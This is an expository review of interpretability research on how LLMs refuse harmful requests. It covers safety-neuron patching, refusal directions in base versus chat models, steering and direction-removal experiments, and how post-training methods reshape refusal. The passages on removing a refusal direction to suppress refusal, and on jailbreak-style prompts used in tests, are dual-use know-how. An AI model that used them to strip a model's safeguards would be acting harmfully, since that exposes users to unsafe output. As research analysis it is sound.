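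A neuron can have a high change score for reasons unrelated to refusal. If preference training also made the replies shorter or more formal, the neurons responsible for that would rank highly too. The score only selects candidates, and patching then tests whether copying their activations as a group makes the replies safer.

### How much of the safety gain the neurons recover

Chen and colleagues trained three base models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, first by SFT on ordinary conversations and then by DPO on pairs of replies ranked by harmlessness. In the patching experiments, they copied activations from the DPO model into either the SFT model or the base model. They copied the activations of the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores, which make up 5.7% of the neurons in Llama-2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

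To measure safety they used a cost model, a judge model that gives each reply a number, with lower numbers for safer replies. Its scores had a correlation of −0.77 with GPT-4's ratings of harmlessness, where higher means safer. The first test set was BeaverTails, a collection of questions designed to elicit harmful answers. On it, the SFT version of Llama-2 had an average cost of −2.4, which fell to −12.0 with the patch, against −11.8 for the DPO model. The recovered share is therefore

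$$\frac{-12.0 - (-2.4)}{-11.8 - (-2.4)} = \frac{-9.6}{-9.4} \approx 1.02$$

The same calculation for all three models, based on the average costs on BeaverTails, gives:

| Model | Receiving model | Before patch | After patch | DPO model | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | SFT | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Llama-2-7B | Base | 2.2 | −7.2 | −11.8 | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
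| Mistral-7B | Base | −1.6 | −9.4 | −13.5 | 66% |
| Gemma-7B | SFT | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Gemma-7B | Base | 1.1 | −8.1 | −13.6 | 63% |

Chen and colleagues report that patching the SFT models recovers over 90% of the DPO models' safety performance. That fits Llama-2 and Mistral, but in Gemma patching recovers only 81% of the gain from SFT to DPO. Dividing Gemma's patched score by its DPO score (−12.6 by −13.6) does give more than 90%, but by that measure the unpatched SFT model already had 60% of the DPO model's safety.

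*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the later published version of the paper, repeats the figure of over 90% and extends it to several test sets. The 2024 scores don't support such a broad claim. Across four test sets and three models, the recovered share for the SFT models ranges from 67% to 104%, and it exceeds 90% in only three of the twelve cases. Patching still recovers most of the gain in every case, even though it involves only a small fraction of the neurons.

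Patching the base models recovers less, partly because they differ more from the source model. The base version of Llama-2 has had neither SFT nor DPO, while the ranking favours neurons that changed between those two stages. In Llama-2, the DPO stage contributed 9.4 of the 14.0 points of improvement from the base model to the DPO model, and the patch also recovered 9.4. In the other two models, the patch recovered more than the DPO stage contributed (7.8 points against 5.9 in Mistral, and 9.2 against 5.4 in Gemma), so the copied activations must also have carried some of what the models learned in SFT.

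Copying so many activations might make replies safer simply by disrupting the model. To check this, Chen and colleagues copied the activations of 20,000 randomly chosen neurons from the DPO model, with the same number in each layer as before, and the cost scores didn't improve. The effect also shrank rapidly for groups of 20,000 neurons further down the ranking. The patched models predicted Wikipedia text almost as well as before. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, stayed at 5.4 for the SFT version of Llama-2 and rose from 5.1 to 5.6 for the base version, close to the DPO model's 5.5.

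The ranking was also stable. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the resulting sets of neurons overlapped by more than 95%. All five runs used the same base model, so the overlap shows that training changes roughly the same neurons each time, but not that different models share a mechanism.

### Safety neurons and refusal

Chen and colleagues call these 20,000 neurons safety neurons, but they measured how harmful the replies were. The cost score falls when a model refuses, gives a harmless answer, changes the subject or writes something useless. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the base version of Mistral scored −1.1 and the SFT version 3.7, so the base model counted as safer even though nobody had post-trained it to refuse. It may simply have failed to produce a usable answer. Without a separate count of refusals, the recovered share can't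 be treated as the share of refusal behavior that was recovered.

The neurons don't seem to be specific to safety either. Chen and colleagues trained a second set of DPO models for helpfulness and found that about 15,000 of the highest-ranked neurons were the same in both sets. Copying these neurons' activations from the helpful model into the safe one made it more helpful and less safe, and copying them from the safe model into the helpful one made it safer and less helpful. The top neurons' vectors promote words for food, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they identified which neurons affect safety but did not explain how.

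In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured refusal directly, as the probability that a response opens with a refusal, in ten models that accept both text and images. They selected neurons by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmless ones that it answered, then checked each candidate against 300 control neurons. The resulting set was much smaller. When they removed neurons, they found that refusal of harmful text depended substantially on an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the total.

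This is consistent with the figure of 20,000, because a few neurons may be necessary for refusal without being sufficient to create it in a model that lacks it, and DPO probably changed much besides refusal. Li and colleagues also define a neuron more broadly, as any single number in the output of an attention block or in several parts of an MLP. The meaning of "safety neuron" varies even more between papers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, use the term for less than 1% of a model's parameters, mostly in self-attention.

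Researchers disagree about whether safety training acts through a small set of neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) found that, in four models, neurons associated with toxic text accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity from DPO. The rest came from shifts spread across all the MLP neurons. Part of the disagreement may come from how the neurons were chosen, since Chen and colleagues pick those that changed most, whatever they represent. Toxicity is also narrower than safety, and a model can become less toxic without refusing more.

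### When activations from two models are comparable

Copying an activation makes sense only if it represents the same thing in both models. A base model and its chat model share an architecture, so each copied component has a counterpart. The two runs must contain the same tokens, so researchers have to use the chat template with both models or with neither. They must also check that training hasn't changed what the component does, which is the hardest condition to verify.

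Chen and colleagues dealt with this by training with (IA)³, which learns a multiplier for each activation without changing the model's weights, as ordinary fine-tuning would. They applied it only in the MLPs. Suppose a neuron adds the vector (1,0) to the residual stream for each unit of activation, and training doubles its activation from 2 to 4. Copying the 4 into the receiving model adds (4,0), as in the source model.

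If ordinary fine-tuning had changed the neuron's vector to (0.8,0.6), an activation of 4 would add (3.2,2.4) in the source model. Copying the 4 into the receiving model would still add (4,0), because that model has kept the old vector, so the patch would not reproduce the source model's effect. Copying the output of an attention head or the residual stream avoids this error, since the researcher transfers the vector directly. Even then, the patch has the same effect only if the later layers of the receiving model respond to the vector as the source model's layers do.

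Prakash and colleagues provide some evidence that a base model can use activations copied from a fine-tuned model. They used two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, one by updating all the weights and the other with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. Activations from both improved the base model's performance. They found this interesting because the fine-tuned models could have encoded the information in different directions or at different magnitudes. However, they tested only one task and two fine-tuned models, and post-training for chat may change a model more.

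The restriction to (IA)³ makes the activations comparable, but it also guarantees part of the result. The base, SFT and DPO models had identical attention weights and differed only in the multipliers on their MLP neurons, so copying all the rescaled activations would have reproduced the DPO model exactly. The recovered share therefore had to reach 100% at some number of neurons. The experiment showed that copying about 3% to 6% of the neurons was enough to recover most of the effect.

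The experiment also couldn't have detected a refusal mechanism that post-training built from new attention patterns or from neurons with new functions, because this kind of training can create neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety neurons are already common in base models and that safety training makes use of them, but in their models the training could do little else. They note that real models often undergo full fine-tuning, and that its effect on safety neurons is unknown. The restricted training was at least fairly effective, since their DPO version of Llama-2 had a cost score of −11.8, close to the −13.97 of Meta's own chat model.

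Even when two models are perfectly comparable, activations patched in at a late layer reflect the computation of earlier layers. Most of the safety neurons in Llama-2 and Mistral are in the deeper layers, so they may produce the safety signal or only pass it on from earlier layers.

To tell whether a component produces a behaviour or relays information from earlier layers, Sun and colleagues compare two kinds of patch on the same input. One copies the component's activations from the trained model into the base model, and the other copies only the component's own weights. If the activations recover the behaviour and the weights don't, the component is probably a relay. In their experiments on instruction following, the signal probably originated in shallow layers, and attention heads in the middle layers gathered it and passed it on. Sun and colleagues measured how closely the model's internal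 state resembled an instruction-following vector, and didn't test refusal.

### Copying the whole residual stream

Neurons contribute only part of the residual stream, since attention heads also write to it. A more complete test would copy the entire stream from a chat model into its base model and count refusals. No published study appears to have done this over whole replies. Chen et al. patched neurons and measured safety, while Prakash et al. and Sun et al. patched between models on other tasks. Studies that patch the full stream and measure refusal, such as *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026), use two runs of the same model.

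Copying the chat model's whole residual stream into the base model at every position after layer 12 discards everything the base model computed in its first 12 layers. The result is a hybrid of the chat model's first 12 layers and the base model's remaining ones. Copying the stream after the last layer instead leaves the base model only to convert it into token scores, so the recovered share will be close to 1 whatever the mechanism is.

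The informative result would be the depth at which the share of refusal recovered begins to rise. If copying the chat model's residual stream into the base model after layer 12 of 32 already recovered 75% of refusal, the base model's last 20 layers could turn those activations into a refusal without any post-training of their own. If the share stayed near zero until layer 28, the result would be ambiguous in the same way as a failed steering-vector transfer.

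## The view that base models already contain a refusal mechanism

On this view, a base model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones and sometimes refuses on that basis, and post-training makes it do so more reliably. The more common assumption is that models learn to refuse only in post-training, since nobody rewards a base model for declining a request. Researchers have run a simple test with steering vectors, and the results suggest that some base models can turn a chat model's activations into a refusal. Copying the whole residual stream would be a more complex test, but it would show this directly.

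### The chat model's direction in the base model

Arditi and colleagues shared the common assumption that base models don't refuse harmful requests, but they wanted to know whether post-training creates the refusal direction or base models already have it. In four pairs of base and chat models, they recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then computed each activation's cosine similarity with the chat model's refusal direction. In the chat models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, and the base models showed a similar pattern.

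In the earlier two-number example, the chat model's refusal direction is (3,0). Suppose a base model's activation is (3,2) on a harmful request and (0,2) on a harmless one. Their cosine similarities with the refusal direction are 0.83 and 0, so the base model separates the two requests along that direction. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the representation already exists in the base model and that post-training repurposes it for refusal.

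However, the result is only a correlation. A base model has to predict text about burglary as well as text about grammar, so it needs to represent the difference between them whether or not it ever refuses. The base models' activations may also align with only the part of the refusal direction that represents harm. To show that base models contain a refusal mechanism, researchers need base models that refuse.

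### How often base models refuse

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, whose chat version is Vicuna 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and generated the most probable continuation of each. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

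The base models refused harmful requests sixteen times as often as harmless ones, which they refused only 3% of the time. A weak model might write "I cannot" for reasons unrelated to harm, but then the two rates should be about the same. Some replies from the Qwen and Gemma base models also closely resembled what a chat model would write. If anything, the phrase list probably undercounts the base models' refusals.

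Kissane and colleagues credit a 2024 study by Qi and colleagues with observing this earlier. Its results show that the base versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B also refuse.

The prompt format affects how base models respond. Qwen's base model could handle the chat template, but Gemma's mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense. Kissane and colleagues therefore changed Gemma's label for the model's turn from "model" to "assistant" and added colons after the labels. For LLaMA 1, they kept the user and assistant labels but left out Vicuna's opening description of a helpful and polite assistant, because the base model might have picked up the behaviour from it.

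In every case, the base model was predicting how someone called an assistant would reply. One reader of the study remarked that it would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". The 48% therefore applies to one character in one format, and Kissane and colleagues warn against putting much weight on exact rates, since small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output a lot. This dependence on the prompt doesn't count against the view, because a prompt can only bring out selective refusals that the model is already able to produce. But it suggests that post-training might raise the refusal rate partly by making the model always reply as an assistant.

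### Adding a refusal vector to the base model

Kissane and colleagues then computed difference-in-means vectors for each chat model and each base model, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They added each vector to the base model's residual stream at every token position, in the layer it came from, with a tuned strength. With a vector from either model, the base models refused more than 88% of the harmful requests, close to the chat models' 90%. The steered base models also refused harmless requests from Alpaca. Removing either vector's direction sharply reduced refusal in the Qwen and Gemma base models but barely changed it in LLaMA 1.

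The chat model's vector shifts the activations in one layer of the base model by a fixed amount. The base model's later layers, which have had no post-training, must turn that shift into a sentence that declines the request. If they do, that direction must already lead to refusal in the base model. The base model's own vector also produces refusals, even though it contains nothing from post-training. Kissane and colleagues conclude that in Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, post-training strengthens a mechanism that the base model already uses.

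The 88% figure is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the strength the researchers chose, and a stronger push might have raised it further. The vector may also represent harm rather than refusal, in which case the base model only responded as it usually does to harmful requests. That would still support a more modest version of the view, in which the base model has a link from recognising harm to declining but may lack a separate representation of refusal.

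The experiment also shows only that the base model responds to the chat model's direction. The chat model might have acquired a second mechanism in post-training and rely mainly on that. Adding the base model's vector to the chat model would test this better, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the refusal direction transfers poorly from the base model to the chat model.

### LLaMA 1 and refusals that claim incapacity

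LLaMA 1 fits the conclusion less well than the other two models. Directions transferred less well between the base model and Vicuna, and the removal test suggests that more than one direction carries refusal in the base model. Still, the base model refused about half of the harmful requests, and adding either vector raised its refusal rate on both harmful and harmless requests, so it too can turn some representation of harm into a refusal.

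The refusals also differ in content. Vicuna's are long explanations of why a request is wrong, whereas the LLaMA 1 base model's are often short and blunt. When Kissane and colleagues steered the base model with its own vector, its replies were often claims that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out, which they call an "incompetent refusal". For example, a reply that the model doesn't know how to pick a lock declines to help with a burglary without objecting to it.

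Phrase lists don't separate these two kinds of refusal, since "I cannot" can open either. The 48% may therefore include replies that have little to do with harm, at least for LLaMA 1. But a pure lack of ability should cause refusals of harmless requests too, and the models seldom refused those. A base model might claim incapacity selectively because people do. A participant in the online discussion of the study guessed that the internet is full of people who say they can't help because they don't know how. If such replies often follow dubious requests, a base model would learn to predict them there.

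Kissane and colleagues suggest that post-training changed the refusal mechanism more in LLaMA 1 than in the newer models. They also offer the explanation that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model. It sometimes just repeated the instruction, and a model with such erratic output may not yield a clean direction, whatever its mechanism. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because LLaMA 1 is older and less capable than the other two models and was trained on different data.

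### Chatbot text and safety data in pretraining

The difference in training data led to the main objection in the replies to the study. Several readers doubted that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 are base models in the usual sense. Both came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their training text may include refusals that ChatGPT wrote and users posted online. One reader also quoted the developers' technical reports. According to the report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, its developers used earlier Qwen models to filter pretraining text and write some of it. They also added instruction data, as they had for previous Qwen models. The report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining text to reduce unsafe content.

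Posted chatbot replies and instruction data may contain refusals for the model to imitate. Filtering could also increase refusal, even though it adds no refusals to the data. Suppose 100 documents contain a request for help with a burglary, and 70 of them continue with help and 30 with a refusal. If the filter removes 60 of the helpful ones, 30 of the remaining 40 contain refusals, and the most likely continuation changes from help to refusal. The reader who proposed filtering as a cause admitted having no explanation for LLaMA 1.

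Kissane and colleagues tested LLaMA 1 to avoid training data that contained replies in the style of ChatGPT. All of the model's web text predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Its other sources, such as books and computer code, make up less than a tenth of the data and are unlikely to contain such replies. The Llama-2 base model that Qi and colleagues studied has a knowledge cutoff of September 2022, also before ChatGPT's release.

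To answer the objection, Kissane and colleagues also tested Pythia 12B, a base model trained on the Pile, a public text collection from 2020. It refused 13% of the harmful requests. When they placed Vicuna's description of a helpful and polite assistant before the request, the rate rose to 100%, although many of these refusals claimed incapacity. Pythia often wrote nonsense, and they gave no refusal rate for harmless requests in their reply, so how selective its refusals were is unclear. Still, the results from Pythia and LLaMA 1 make it unlikely that ChatGPT's output explains all refusal in base models. Kissane and colleagues accepted that too little is known about how Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were made, and added this to the study's limitations.

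The objection is more about where the mechanism came from than whether it exists. If Qwen 1.5 learned to refuse from chatbot text in its pretraining data, it still had the mechanism before its post-training began. But its developers would then have effectively moved part of post-training into pretraining, and the finding would be little evidence of what a model learns from human writing alone. LLaMA 1, Llama-2 and Pythia are the relevant models for that question, and the evidence from them is weaker.

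More recent base models refuse at very different rates. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, out of 200 harmful requests, a Qwen base model refused 97.5%, a LLaMA model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. Post-training raised all three rates, though Qwen's could rise by at most 2.5 percentage points. The paper suggests filtering and safety examples in pretraining as a possible cause. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the Qwen base model also refused more harmless prompts than the Llama and Gemma base models did, which is consistent with developers using different training data.

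Some researchers deliberately add refusals to pretraining data. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a dataset that turns harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant politely declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests a related idea by training base models on text that includes reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, the ordinary base model failed in 9.9% of cases on one test of harmful completions, while two versions trained with such reflections failed in 2.9% and 1.0%. Since the researchers trained these models themselves, they could attribute the difference to the text. But the test measured harmful completions, which a model can avoid without refusing.

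Pretraining data can also have an effect on refusal that appears only after further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differ in the last part of their pretraining data. After SFT, none of the other five differed significantly in refusal from the version with safety data. The six versions diverged after the same DPO training, and the version with safety data refused harmful requests most consistently. A test across all six versions gave an F statistic of 3.3 after SFT, just past the usual threshold for significance with three training runs per version, and 16.4 after DPO. This supports the idea that post-training builds on what the model learned in pretraining, and it means that two models with equal refusal rates may still respond differently to further training.

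### Base models with public training data

The OLMo models allow a cleaner test because their developer has released the training data and checkpoints from each stage of training. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) gave 60 harmful prompts to the base version of OLMo 2 1B and to four later checkpoints, and used a judge model to count refusals. The base model refused few of the prompts, while the SFT checkpoint and the three after it refused nearly all of them.

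This result is hard to reconcile with the view, and with the idea that chatbot text in pretraining is enough to explain refusal. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) notes that Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining data, contains conversations with AI assistants. The paper studies how models refer to themselves, and finds that the OLMo 2 base model did not improve at this over four trillion tokens of such data. If exposure to assistant conversations were enough, OLMo 2 should refuse more than Pythia or LLaMA 1, whose data predate ChatGPT. It appears to refuse less than LLaMA 1, though the studies used different prompts and measures. The OLMo model, with one billion parameters, is also much smaller than either. But Qwen 1.5 has only half a billion, so size can't be the whole explanation.

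The base version of a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, contains only a weak precursor of the chat model's refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed one refusal direction in the base model and one in the chat model, using the same contrast between prompts. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.155, about twice the 0.070 that random directions with a similar spread to the model's activations rarely exceed.

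A supporter of the view can reply that a low similarity between directions doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, as Cheng and colleagues showed for vectors within one chat model. Testing whether OLMo-3's base and chat models share a mechanism would require an intervention, such as adding the chat model's vector to the base model and counting refusals.

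## The view that post-training builds a new refusal mechanism

On the opposing view, post-training creates most of what makes a chat model refuse. Its proponents can accept that base models represent harm, and even that some of them refuse, but they think the chat model relies on something new that it learned from examples of refusal. The best evidence comes from moving a vector from the base model into the chat model. If post-training only strengthened an existing mechanism, the base model's refusal vector should work at least as well in the chat model, which refuses far more readily.

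### Truthfulness as a comparison

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* compares refusal with truthfulness to rule out one explanation for a vector's failure to transfer, that post-training rearranges the residual stream so much that no direction keeps its meaning. The researchers took the difference between mean activations on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on false ones. They did this in a base, an SFT and a chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the three truthfulness directions were very similar. A classifier built from the base model's direction sorted the chat model's activations about as accurately as one built from the chat model's own direction. The gap was under 4 percentage points on each of six sets of statements, and the base model's direction did better on three.

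Steering the chat model by adding or subtracting the base model's truthfulness direction also made it switch its answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, the effect was within 0.04 of the effect of the chat model's own direction. The base and chat versions of Mistral-7B gave similar results.

To study factual knowledge, the researchers used cross-model patching, which copies activations from one model into another. Copying from the base model into a post-trained model almost always had the expected effect on the post-trained model's judgement of a statement, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. They conclude that post-trained models can still use the base model's representations of facts but have also developed new ones.

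Refusal shows the opposite pattern. Kissane and colleagues had already found that a chat model's refusal vector works in its base model, and the new experiments tested the base model's refusal vector in post-trained models.

### The base model's refusal vector in chat models

The researchers computed the refusal vectors by the method of Arditi and colleagues and added them at a strength of 1. They then counted how many of 100 harmless requests each model refused, using a list of set phrases:

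| Receiving model | No vector | Its own vector | SFT model's vector | Base model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1% | 59% | not tested | (its own) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 1% | 100% | (its own) | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat | 3% | 68% | not tested | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 2% | 75% | not tested | 9% |

The strongest evidence for this view comes from the Llama chat model. A vector that makes the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests makes the chat model refuse only 8% of them, even though the chat model normally refuses far more harmful requests than the base model (98% versus 21%). The chat model is not hard to steer, since its own vector made it refuse everything.

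Removal tests support this view for Llama and Gemma, where removing the base model's direction had little effect on the chat model's refusals. In Qwen, however, removing the base model's direction reduced refusal almost as much as removing the chat model's own. The paper counts Qwen as a failed transfer, but the transfer failed only in the attempt to induce refusal. Qwen 1.5 is also one of the two models in which Kissane and colleagues concluded that post-training strengthens an existing mechanism.

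The Llama SFT model doesn't fit the view either, because the base model's vector made it refuse 85% of harmless requests. The researchers suggest that the SFT model is more inclined to refuse in general and that DPO reduced this tendency in the chat model. But Meta didn't build the chat model from this SFT model. The Tülu 3 developers made the SFT model by training Meta's base model on their own data, while Meta trained the chat model separately. The gap between 85% and the chat model's 8% could therefore come from DPO, the data or anything else the two developers did differently.

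Two developers post-trained the same base model on different data, yet the vector from one of the resulting models works almost perfectly in the other (98% in the table). If post-training built refusal from nothing, there would be no obvious reason for the two models to end up with such similar directions. The refusals in their training data may have been similar enough to produce this, or something in the base model may have shaped both directions.

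### Whether the base model's vector is too weak

A difference-in-means vector from a base model may be a poor measure of its refusal mechanism, because the base model rarely refuses. The Llama base model answered about four in five harmful requests, so the average activation on harmful requests comes mostly from requests it didn't refuse.

A base model that refuses less often can yield a weaker refusal vector than the chat model, even if both have the same mechanism. Suppose that in both models, a harmful request adds 1 to the first number of an activation and a refusal adds 2 to the second. If the base model refuses 21% of harmful requests, the chat model refuses 98%, and both refuse almost no harmless ones, the difference in means is (1, 0.42) in the base model and (1, 1.96) in the chat model. The base model's vector would then raise the refusal number only about a fifth as much as the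 chat model's vector does. At a strength of 1, that might not be enough to make the chat model refuse.

However, these two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.76, and changing the size of the refusal component can't make it noticeably lower. The paper describes the actual similarity between the base model's direction and the other two as "very low", so a shortage of refusals probably isn't the whole explanation. It also doesn't explain why the same vector was strong enough to make the base model refuse more than half of the harmless requests. The chat model may need a stronger vector because its developer trained it to answer such requests. Trying several strengths, as Kissane and colleagues did, would have tested this.

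The low similarity may be partly due to how the researchers chose the vectors. For each Llama model, they selected the best-performing layer and token position. All three vectors came from layer 11, but the base model's came from the fourth-to-last token of a plain "User:" and "Assistant:" format, and the chat model's came from the last token of its chat template. Vectors from different tokens can differ even within one model. The truthfulness directions all came from the last token of the statement, so they didn't have this problem. In Qwen and Gemma, the base and chat vectors came from the same layer and token position, and the steering results support the view for Gemma but only partly for Qwen.

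### From base model to chat model in OLMo 2

Checkpoints from successive stages of one model's training can show when a working refusal direction appears. Labunets computed a difference-in-means vector in every layer of the five OLMo 2 1B checkpoints (base, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning, and the final chat model) and ran a removal test on each. Removing the direction had almost no effect in the base model but clearly reduced refusal in the SFT model and all later ones.

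The result for the base model is weak evidence. Because this model seldom refuses, removing the vector would have had no effect whether or not a refusal mechanism existed. Adding the vector to the base model would have been a better test, but it could also miss an inactive mechanism. If the model refuses nothing, the difference in means contains only what distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. In the calculation above, that difference would be (1, 0).

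From the SFT checkpoint onwards, the refusal directions stayed close to the final chat model's across the layers, and the vectors had similar lengths. So SFT seems to establish the direction, and the later stages mostly leave it in place.

How much refusal depends on the direction does change after SFT. Removing the direction had a much smaller effect in the SFT model than in the three later ones. Similarly, in the Llama experiments, refusal depended far less on the model's own direction in the Tülu SFT model than in Meta's chat model. Later training may make refusal depend more on a direction that SFT has already established, although two comparisons are too few to be sure.

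Labunets warns that the checkpoints differ in their training objectives, data and history, so the comparison can't show what any one stage caused. This matters most for the step from base model to SFT model, because during SFT a model learns to follow instructions and use a chat template as well as to refuse. The refusal examples may have created the direction, or learning to reply as an assistant may have activated something the base model already had. Researchers could test this by training the same base model on the same conversations with and without refusals.

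### Three training methods from the same base model

Nguyen and colleagues had more control over the training because they did it themselves, using three methods on each of three base models. Their SFT and SFT-with-reasoning models used the same 20,000 prompts, so they differ mainly in whether the replies contain reasoning. They used a different set of 11,179 prompts for ORPO, which needs pairs of replies. Any difference between ORPO and the other two methods could therefore be due to the data.

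Each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other methods' directions. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from SFT with reasoning. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. Random variation in the prompts doesn't explain the differences. When Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the directions from resampled prompts, the new directions' similarity to the originals was generally above 0.9, although it dropped to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some early and middle layers of Qwen3-8B.

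This supports the view, because if post-training only amplified a direction in the base model, all three methods should have amplified the same one. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a base model could contain several mechanisms for refusal, and each method might strengthen a different one.

Nguyen and colleagues also looked for the components responsible for refusal, which together they call a refusal circuit. They patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts within each trained model and selected the five layers with the largest effects. They screened the attention heads and MLPs in those layers with attribution patching, which estimates a patch's effect from gradients. They then patched the MLPs and the most promising heads to measure their effects directly, expressing each effect as a version of the recovered share.

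In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect after SFT was an attention head that worked against refusal (−0.33). Its effect shrank to −0.20 after SFT with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. After SFT with reasoning, a late MLP that promoted refusal had the largest effect (0.90). In Gemma, the tested components had fairly even effects after SFT and ORPO (0.24 to 0.47 each), but after SFT with reasoning, some MLPs promoted refusal and others suppressed it. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three methods.

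So the training method changes the circuit, but the base model also affects the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues traced circuits only in the trained models, so they can't say which components already had the same role in the base model. They also appear to have trained each model once, so some of the differences between methods might be differences between runs. In Gemma, the ranking of components was also unstable for SFT and ORPO. Rankings from resampled prompts had an average correlation with the original ranking of only 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for SFT with reasoning.

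### How the training method affects steering

The same models show whether the training method changes how easily a vector can induce refusal. Nguyen and colleagues steered each model towards refusal with its own direction, using 250 harmful prompts written to get around refusal. They counted harmful replies with a safety classifier and checked the model's general knowledge on 200 multiple-choice questions. The table compares strengths of 0 and 20 in the layers where the direction was longest relative to the model's activations:

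| Model | Training | Harmful replies | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT with reasoning | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT with reasoning | 32.4% → 30.8% | 64.5% → 59.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 16.4% → 7.6% | 49.5% → 34.0% |

Training with reasoning made Gemma easier to steer than plain SFT did, but made Qwen much harder to steer, so no general ranking of methods by steerability holds across models. The Gemma ORPO model isn't informative here because it gave harmful replies to only 3.2% of the prompts before steering. In Llama, a steering strength of 10 cut the knowledge score to 0–4% under every method, so steering had damaged the model long before it reached the strength in the table.

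Some of the improvement in Qwen may also reflect damage to the model. After SFT, its harmful replies almost disappeared, but its knowledge score halved, and a safety classifier would count an incoherent reply as harmless. Small differences in the table mean little, because the Qwen ORPO model's knowledge score was 49.5% in one experiment and 57.0% in another at a strength of 0, when the vector should have no effect.

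### A rotated direction or lost steerability

When a steering vector works before training and fails afterwards, the direction may have moved, or the model may have become less responsive to steering in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that can distinguish these explanations. Each newly trained model is steered twice, once with the vector from its starting SFT model and once with a vector recomputed in the new model.

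Suppose the SFT model's refusal vector is (3,0), and adding it to the model's average activation on harmless prompts makes the model refuse. After further training, adding (3,0) no longer causes refusal. If the recomputed vector is (0,3) and adding it does cause refusal, the direction has rotated. If the recomputed vector also fails, the model can no longer be steered to refuse, at least with vectors computed this way.

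Bhalla and colleagues also measure refusal over a range of steering strengths and plot it as a dose-response curve, which is normally S-shaped. At a single strength, a recomputed vector that points the right way but is too short could be mistaken for a loss of steerability. On the curve, a short vector shifts the S to higher strengths, whereas a real loss of steerability flattens it.

They used this control to understand why some attempts to improve refusal had gone wrong. Their models first went through SFT and then DPO on Dolci, a public post-training dataset. DPO made them refuse fewer harmful requests, because some of the replies marked as preferred comply with unsafe requests. Bhalla and colleagues then repeated DPO with several changes meant to preserve or strengthen refusal:

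- **Data filtering** removed training examples that taught the unwanted behaviour.
- **Reward shaping** added a term to the training objective that rewards refusal.
- **Steering on preferred replies** added the refusal vector while the model learned from the preferred replies.
- **Steering on rejected replies** added the vector while the model processed the rejected ones.

The SFT model's vector lost much of its effect in the models trained with steering on preferred replies. Recomputing the vector restored only some of the effect, which suggests that the direction had rotated and the models had also become less steerable. Steering on rejected replies preserved the direction better, and the resulting models responded to the vector more like those trained with data filtering or reward shaping.

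Bhalla and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict during training. Some preferred replies comply with harmful requests, while the added vector pushes the model to refuse them. To reproduce those replies, the model has to learn to counteract the vector, and it still does so after training. When the vector is added on rejected replies instead, it accounts for refusals that DPO would otherwise train the model to avoid, so training puts less pressure on the model to counteract it.

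These experiments start from models that already refuse, so they can't show how refusal first arises. They do show that a later training stage can change both the refusal direction and the model's response to it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* makes the same two comparisons for the step from base to chat model, though only at a strength of 1. In the Llama chat model, the base model's vector induced refusal of 8% of harmless requests, while the chat model's own vector induced refusal of 100%. For Gemma, the rates were 9% and 75%. Both chat models are therefore highly steerable, but with their own vectors rather than the base model's.

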